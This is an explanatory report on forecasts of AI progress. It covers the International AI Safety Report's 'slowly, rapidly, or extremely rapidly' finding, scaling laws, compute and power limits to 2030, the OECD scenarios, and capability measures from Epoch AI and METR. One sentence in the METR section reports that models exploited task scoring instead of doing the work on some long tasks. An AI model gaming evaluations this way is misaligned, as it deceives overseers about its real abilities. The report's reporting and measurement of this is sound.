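# How fast general-purpose AI will advance: the question left open by the International AI Safety Report 2025

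## What did the 2025 report conclude, and why did experts disagree?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage those risks. Governments agreed to support it in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in the UK. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report, and 96 experts contributed. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies) nominated an advisory panel. The UK government gave operational support, but the writers had full control of the content, and they recommended no policies. The report considers evidence published before 5 December 2024 and came out in January 2025, shortly before a follow-up summit in Paris.

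The report covers general-purpose AI, which is AI that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. This is a less demanding standard than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI that equals or surpasses people on almost all cognitive tasks. Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In the first and broadest stage, pre-training, the model learns from very large amounts of data by predicting parts of it, such as the next word of a text. In 2024 this stage used most of the compute, the computing resources needed to train or run a model, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. Later stages refine the model with smaller and more carefully chosen data. "Scaling" means giving a model more compute and data. Researchers track improvements in a model's capabilities (the range of tasks it can do, and how well) with benchmarks, which are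 fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems.

### The finding

The International AI Safety Report 2025 states, as the first key point of Section 1.3, that capabilities in the coming years "could advance slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". It adds that "expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories", and that policymakers would need to account for all of them.

The three adverbs come from the interim version of May 2024, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), to which 75 experts contributed. Its claim was a little weaker: experts "variously support the possibility" of each speed. The January version added that the evidence, too, supported each speed. According to the interim summary, some experts thought a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or even likely.

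Neither version defined the three words or gave a rate of improvement, a list of abilities or a probability for any of them. The only time frame was "the coming months and years". The statement is reasonable as advice to plan for a wide range of outcomes, but it is nearly unfalsifiable as a forecast, because almost anything that happened afterwards would fit one of the three speeds.

Experts disagreed on three questions behind this finding. The first was whether developers could keep adding compute and data at the pace of the previous decade, given the limits on money, chips, electricity and text. The second was whether AI systems would soon do enough AI research to speed it up. The third was whether existing methods have limits that more compute and data cannot overcome. The third question affects how much the other two matter, because if existing methods reach such limits, extra compute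 will bring little progress, and so will faster research that only refines those methods.

### Do existing methods have a ceiling?

Nearly all general-purpose AI uses deep learning, in which a network of simple connected units adjusts the strength of its connections until its predictions improve. Sceptics hold that networks trained this way lack some components of intelligence, and that making them larger will not add these. In the interim report, Bengio listed the missing components: causal reasoning, common sense, the ability to form an abstraction from limited data, and a flexible internal model of how the world works. If the sceptics are right, general-purpose AI will probably advance slowly, because large advances will require new ideas. Such ideas are rare and unpredictable, and even a good one takes time to adapt to existing hardware and software.

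Much of their evidence comes from mistakes that a person would not make. A model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" cannot always answer the question "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" Language models make more arithmetic mistakes when the numbers are rare in their training data, as one would expect if they partly relied on recalling answers instead of working them out. Adding obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school word problems cut the accuracy of one of the best models of 2024 by 17.5%. Some models had also been trained on the solutions to a benchmark, so their high scores on it were little evidence of ability.

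Long tasks are a separate difficulty. If a system gets each step of a problem right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes an *n*-step problem with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, that is 82% for ten steps and 36% for fifty, so even a fairly reliable system would fail most long projects. Two studies that Bengio cites found that error rates rose faster with the number of steps than they would if the chance of error at each step were constant.

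Those who expect scaling to work point first to past progress. In 2019 GPT-2, then the most advanced language model, could not reliably write a coherent paragraph or always count to ten. Five years later, much larger models built on the same broad principles held long conversations, wrote short programs and scored highly on university entrance exams. Researchers had also measured scaling laws, regularities that link a model's size, data or compute to its performance, and these had held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in training compute. Bengio cautioned that these laws are observed patterns, with no mathematical guarantee outside the tested range. He also cautioned that they describe overall performance, such as accuracy at predicting the next word, so they are little help in predicting when a particular ability will appear. For example, large models became able to add big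 numbers step by step at a certain scale, in some accounts quite suddenly.

A more direct answer to the charge of memorisation is to set problems whose solutions the model cannot have seen. By late 2024, AI systems had reached medal level on problems from recent International Olympiads in mathematics and computer science. Bengio also argued that evidence of memorisation is not evidence that a model cannot reason, since the same model may do both.

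This left the argument open at the end of 2024. The odd failures were good evidence that AI systems were unreliable in ways people are not, but little evidence about whether more training would fix that. The record since GPT-2 was good evidence that many apparent limits had been temporary, though the remaining ones might not be.

### What o1 and o3 changed

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers and so uses more compute per question. During training, it learned from which of its own lines of reasoning led to correct answers. o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of science questions that people without a doctorate in the field cannot answer correctly even with internet access. The best score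 on it rose from 33% in June 2023 to 49% in May 2024, and a preview version of o1 then reached 70%, about the level of specialists.

Developers could thus improve performance by letting an existing model work longer on each question, as well as by training a larger one. But two studies found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the compute used on a question. Each doubling of compute adds about the same amount, so steady improvement needs exponentially more compute.

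o1 complicated both sides' arguments about limits. Sceptics had said that progress in reasoning needed a conceptual breakthrough, but o1 achieved a large gain through a refinement of existing techniques. That gain did not come simply from larger pre-training, which many believers in scaling had relied on. Bengio described the new approach as a possible way past earlier limitations, or as a substitute if the returns from traditional scaling fell. The same preview version of o1 also lost 17.5% of its accuracy when given irrelevant sentences.

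Between the end of the writing period and publication, OpenAI shared early test results for its next reasoning model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them at the front of the report. The model had done much better than any predecessor on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and it outperformed many human experts on some of them. It had also made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio wrote that he, like many other experts, had until recently believed such a result was "out of reach". The note's chart identifies the test as ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI's designer meant it to resist memorisation, and the evaluation used semi-secret questions. The result was therefore directly relevant to one of the sceptics' main premises, that AI models cannot abstract from little data.

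In the note, Bengio, the report's chair, took the o3 results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He added that nothing was yet public about how o3 performed on real-world, open-ended work. The finding in Section 1.3 stayed the same, although Bengio had in effect told readers that the case for AI advancing "slowly" was weaker than when the experts wrote the finding.

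### The sceptical case after reasoning models

Over 2025 reasoning models became routine, and the dispute shifted to what explained their success. In July 2025 several general-purpose models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. The *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (2025), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, reviewed the remaining objections. One study found that reasoning models could not solve puzzles above a certain complexity even with adequate compute, and the researchers suspected sophisticated pattern-matching. In another, performance fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased benchmark questions. Models also fixed on wrong answers early, and sometimes reached right answers through faulty logic. In an opinion article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), Bengio, Clare and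 Prunkl, who led the writing team, nonetheless argued that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. That suggested to them that developers had more ways to improve models without larger runs still to find, and that continued improvement was more likely than a plateau.

By February 2026 sceptics had a more precise argument, which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD. Citing Song, Han and Goodman, they describe the view that AI systems work mainly by memorising and interpolating, and that their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. If current capabilities come mainly from memorising and interpolating, progress would at some point hit a ceiling, and systems would need to reason more flexibly and learn from less data to get past it at reasonable cost. Hobbs and colleagues also cite evidence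 against this view. In some studies, models form reusable concepts, combine them and apply rules consistently, at least to some extent. Studies of models' internal workings have also found structures that support abstraction. Models still did worse on systematic reasoning tasks unlike those in their training data.

Two further points in the OECD paper supported the sceptics. First, gains from training models to reason seemed to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pre-training, and they were largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Second, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, was a disappointment. Users in blind comparisons did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, although it cost $150 per million output tokens (word fragments), against $10 for GPT-4o. The evidence from GPT-4.5 is weak, however, because the model did better than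 its predecessors on a range of benchmarks and users' ratings partly reflect a model's tone.

The remaining claim was narrower than the one made in 2024. These objections concern whether AI systems' ability to solve hard new problems in some fields extends to work where nobody can quickly verify success. Few of them are about whether that ability exists.

The interim report, the 2025 report and the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), each list things that most experts judged AI unable to do, and comparing the lists shows how the limits have moved. All three lists include useful household robotics and reliably avoiding false statements. The 2025 and 2026 lists also include independent projects lasting several days. The 2026 list included mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight as well, but that entry went out of date within the year, as AI systems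 proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

### Four scenarios for 2030

The second edition, published in February 2026, replaced the words "slowly", "rapidly" and "extremely rapidly" with four more concrete scenarios for 2030, which its writers developed with the OECD. These scenarios are the closest thing to a definition that those words have received.

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | What people still provide | Historical analogue |
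|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | A range of tasks that take people hours, done quickly but unreliably | Detailed prompts, context and review | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, including work on a computer and the web | Clearly scoped tasks, guidance and review of important decisions | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" |
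| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take people a month, with some learning on the job | High-level directions and bounds | Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, towards broad goals that the systems can revise | Collaboration where necessary | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

"Slowly" roughly matches the second row, "rapidly" the third and "extremely rapidly" the fourth. A complete stall is new, since the 2025 wording did not clearly allow for one. Even in the fastest scenario, robots mostly lag behind people at physical work unless developers built them for the specific task. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress will have slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

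The scenarios in the table differ on the questions that experts already disputed. Progress stalls if larger training runs and stronger reasoning models bring diminishing returns, or if investment drops, and no breakthrough makes up for it. It slows if scaling still helps but reasoning fails to generalise and systems remain poor at learning continuously and monitoring their own thinking. It continues if compute and data keep growing until 2030 and developers find ways around those weaknesses. The OECD's scenario for acceleration assumes major algorithmic breakthroughs and a growing contribution from AI to its own development.

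Hobbs and colleagues built the scenarios from published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025. They scored each scenario on nine abilities, from language and creativity to physical manipulation, on a five-level scale whose top level is human performance. The best systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on all nine. Like the 2025 report, the paper assigns no probabilities, and its authors judged the evidence insufficient to discount any of the four scenarios. But it describes the speeds in terms of observable abilities, so people will be able to check in 2030 whether AI systems can complete a month's professional work from high-level directions.

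Bengio and colleagues reported in the 2026 edition that there was still "little expert consensus" on which scenario to expect. But they said developments since January 2025 had largely been consistent with the rapid trajectories of the first report. They cited advances in scientific reasoning and in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision), and the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies had committed to data centres. A single fast year is evidence against the view that a plateau had already begun in 2024. It is much weaker evidence about 2030, because both slower scenarios start with the same fast years and diverge only after 2025.

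## How fast are computing power, data and algorithms growing, and how long can that continue?

Developers improve AI models both by training them with more compute and data and by finding methods that make better use of these inputs. Researchers can measure the inputs more easily than capabilities, so many forecasts start from them. The International AI Safety Report 2025 gave yearly growth rates for the most advanced models, mostly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. Each year, compute for pre-training had grown by a factor of about 4, the amount of data by about 2.5, and the energy that chips used during training by about 3. Algorithmic efficiency had also improved by a factor of about 3 a year, so matching the previous year's performance took about a third as much compute. Chips had improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so most of the growth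 in compute came from buying more chips.

Gains in compute and efficiency multiply. A developer who uses 4 times as much compute as the year before, and uses it 3 times as efficiently, gets a result that would have taken 12 times as much compute with the previous year's methods. If both rates hold for three years, compute grows by a factor of 64 and efficiency by a factor of 27, for a combined factor of 1,728.

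The efficiency estimate is less certain than the compute estimate. Researchers can calculate compute from the number of chips and the length of a training run, but they have to infer efficiency by comparing models that differ in many ways at once. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put the growth of compute at 5 times a year and the gain in efficiency at 2 to 6 times a year. Together these give combined growth of 10 to 30 times a year, or 1,000 to 27,000 times over three years, a range wide enough to allow very different outcomes even if everyone agrees on the growth of compute.

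### What scaling laws predict

Pre-training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a simple formula fitted the final loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what a person will write next is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from experiments.

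Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of model parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with 100 times more compute should train a model 10 times larger on 10 times more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces this rule to the near equality of α and β, the exponents for model size and data in the equation that predicts the model's loss.

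If developers split their compute in the best way, the second and third terms both shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, 0.339 and 0.285, make that power about −0.155, so 100 times more compute roughly halves the part of the loss that training can remove (100 to the power −0.155 is 0.49). *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. With the corrected exponents, 44% would remain instead of 49%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

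But half of the removable loss is a small part of the total. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their rule, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is *E*. With 100 times more compute, the loss would fall to about 1.89, an improvement of 4%. The formula does not predict what a model with a 4% lower loss will be able to do.

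One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a new ability that matters for one word in ten thousand will barely change it. Another is that models learn after pre-training through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on this later stage. Kaplan is chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic and published the company's loss figures in December 2026.

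According to a Japanese summary of those figures, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149), so a forecaster who knew only the loss would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

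Scaling laws have still been very useful to developers. Chinchilla beat an earlier model, Gopher, on a wide range of tests using the same compute. Gopher was four times larger but had been trained on far less text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new rule for splitting compute between model size and training text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for small models and up to 4 for the largest. Gains of this kind, which come from better training methods on the same chips, are called algorithmic efficiency.

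### More compute for each answer

Developers can also use more compute on each answer, as they do with reasoning models, but the returns are roughly logarithmic, so large gains require far more compute. If each doubling of compute adds 3 percentage points to a test score, a gain of 30 points takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much compute per question. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues show that a model called s1 did substantially better on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science when it could use more compute.

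A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question. This route therefore depends heavily on how much models cost to run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson which found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell about 47% per quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold per year. At that rate, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. Logarithmic returns mean that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the computation used, and falling costs make that much easier to afford.

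The factor of 13 and the report's estimate of 3 measure different things, so the newer figure does not replace the older one. The older figure is how fast the compute needed to train a model falls, while the newer one is how fast the cost of getting results falls, which also depends on chip prices. The rate at which cost falls also varies greatly with the level of performance chosen. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year.

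Even as costs fall, supply may not keep up with demand. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its recent findings, estimates that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. But in May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

### What could stop growth before 2030?

If compute kept growing fourfold each year, the largest training runs would be about 100 times the size of 2023's largest by the end of 2026, and about 10,000 times by 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* is the main source for the case that this is physically possible. Epoch's researchers estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so those runs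 would be 10,000 times larger.

| Constraint | What might be available by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million times |
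| Delays within a run | Chip networks of the kind in use in 2024 | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Epoch expected **power** to limit training runs first. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by a factor of 2, and a longer run by a factor of 3. The run would still need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together were using about 20 gigawatts at the time. A single campus might supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so the largest runs would probably have to draw on several sites.

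**Chips** were the next most likely limit. The bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch's central estimate was that manufacturers could supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The estimate allowed for several companies sharing the supply and for some chips being used to serve users instead of training models.

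The estimate for **data** has the widest range. The indexed web held about 500 trillion words, and Epoch expected it to be 50% larger by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable data, but nobody knows how much training on video improves a language model. Bengio warned in the 2025 report that developers could use up human-written internet text by 2030. Models can also produce training data, though most successes have been in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the output.

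**Delays** are the limit that growth would reach last. In each training step, data must pass through the network's layers in order and back again, which takes a minimum time however many chips are available. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain point this helps less and less. Larger models also need more steps, so eventually their training cannot finish within a reasonable time.

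All four estimates assume that someone is willing to pay, which Epoch mostly did not examine. It said only that growth on this scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the 2026 edition, the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in compute, and the next generation could cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

Companies have so far been willing to spend the money. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Stewart puts Anthropic's revenue at about $65 billion a year, so at least one developer now earns more than it spends on compute. The companies that build the data centres are under more strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle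 was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, still considers exponential growth likely to continue until 2030. It lists a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. That seems to me to fit the table, since the physical limits leave some room for growth, while investors could change their minds within months.

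### Did training runs grow 100-fold by the end of 2026?

A training run 100 times larger than GPT-4's would use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest run that Epoch lists in an undated summary of its findings is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4's. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4, so until then the record had grown about fourfold a year, as the report assumed. To reach 100 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2026, the record had to grow another fourfold, and no published figure shows that it did.

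Public estimates of the compute used to train recent models are mostly informed guesses. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI labels each estimate as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. High-precision estimates are calculated from known quantities, such as parameter count and dataset size. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is low-precision because it is based on a remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is speculative and comes from comparing it with other models.

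Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that many used far less. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) added that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as pre-training.

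"Most" allows for exceptions, which may include Anthropic's strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, used a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0 and guessed 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model due to start pre-training in January 2027. Neither number comes from Anthropic. Even the larger figure would be only 75 times GPT-4's, and that model would arrive after the deadline.

The projection of 100-fold growth was therefore probably too high, unless a company has made a larger run without publishing its size. A shortage of hardware does not explain the shortfall. The largest data centre in Epoch's summary, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% of its top speed, it could finish a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in under three months.

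Developers seem to have found better uses for the chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting large amounts of compute into experiments to find out which training methods work before they commit to a long run. Without that step, a long run can bring little improvement. Grok 4, for example, was pre-trained on a record amount of data but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its GPT-4.5, yet did better on a range of benchmarks.

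### Can the growth continue to 2030?

The 2026 edition gives two very different figures for growth by 2030. Bengio and colleagues write that the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times more training compute than today's, but elsewhere they write that compute could grow 125-fold "without hitting hard limits in energy, chips, or data". The larger figure is the current trend of fivefold growth a year continued for five years, which gives 3,125. The smaller one equals three years of the same growth, but Bengio and colleagues do not explain where it comes from.

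Epoch's study suggests that 125-fold growth is more plausible than 3,000-fold growth. Growing 125-fold from Grok 4 gives about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well below the 2 × 10²⁹ that Epoch thought feasible. Growing 3,000-fold gives 1.5 × 10³⁰, more than seven times what Epoch thought feasible, so that figure is better read as an extrapolation of a trend than as a forecast.

Growth in the supply of chips has also slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from about 6 times a year in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Total capacity has grown faster, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity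 is doubling every 7 months*. But if additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total's growth will gradually slow to that rate.

Training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips for long. If the largest run grows 5 times a year while capacity grows 2.5 times, the share of the world's chips it needs doubles every year and is 16 times as large after four years. Longer runs and less precise arithmetic can delay this limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, which also leaves some room for growth. Still, growth of 5 times a year looks hard to sustain to 2030 unless chip production speeds up again.

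*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the same forum, goes further, arguing that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, at about the time that natural text runs out. Progress that took six years after ChatGPT's release might then take 20 to 25. The argument depends on the assumption that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities that pre-training has already created. If reasoning training can create new and general abilities, slower growth in pre-training matters much less.

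According to Anthropic's figures for 2026, the company advanced the frontier with training runs less than five times the size of GPT-4's, which is evidence against a close link between the size of training runs and the pace of progress. This does not show that compute has stopped mattering. Anthropic's spending on compute grew about fourfold a year over the same period, and AI companies use large shares of the compute they buy for experiments and for serving users. A shortage of chips would slow the experiments that produce better methods, even if no single training run came close to the limits in Epoch's study.

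## How fast have capabilities advanced since the report, and how did the forecasts fare?

Researchers also measure capabilities directly, because nobody can tell what a model can do from the compute used to train it. Epoch AI notes that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, so a single benchmark cannot track progress for long. Two measures cover longer periods. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. The time horizon, from the non-profit evaluator METR, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

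### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the index from nearly 40 benchmarks. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*. The model's expected score is then roughly

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together from the published scores. GPT-4 and a model from late 2026 may have no informative benchmark in common, but the models released between them provide the links. The units are arbitrary: Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

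In its first analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In a later analysis, using data up to September 2026, it found a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether this speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and testing how well each predicted later data. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times steeper. A fourth measure, based on a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected.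 The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

The record stayed close to the new trend until the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when the trend line was at 162. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 169, and on 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Epoch's trend implied about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, so the score was at the top of the range expected from steady progress. The record rose 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, about twice the trend rate. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. Epoch changed its statistical method in the autumn, but that moved the scores of strong models by only about a point on average.

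A single score doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. When Astra came out, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put it at 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch's overall index had Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1, while a rival index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had them level.

The choice of benchmarks can determine whether an acceleration appears. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, probably with more agentic coding tasks. On that version, Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, represented about six months of progress in two months, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Outside estimates put the same model on trend on Epoch's scale. The index is also better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between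 them, because ten points at the top of the scale may not mean as much in practice as ten points lower down.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon has more natural units. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times per task and fits a curve for the chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes people a time *t*:

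*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.8, so it is always shorter than *h*. In August 2025, for example, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply that each doubling of task length cut the model's odds of success by a little over 40%.

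A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. It does not mean that the model can do any two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that each has clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people timed on them had no background in the project, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

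The March 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the test, expanding it from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revision left the estimated doubling time for the whole period at 196 days, but shortened it from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

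| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (January 2026 estimate) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |

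The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR had too few long tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest and relied on estimates for the others. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, which METR corrected from an initial 14.5, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. The longest task in the set took people only 30 hours, and when METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

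In November 2026, METR replaced the test with an update that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

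The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

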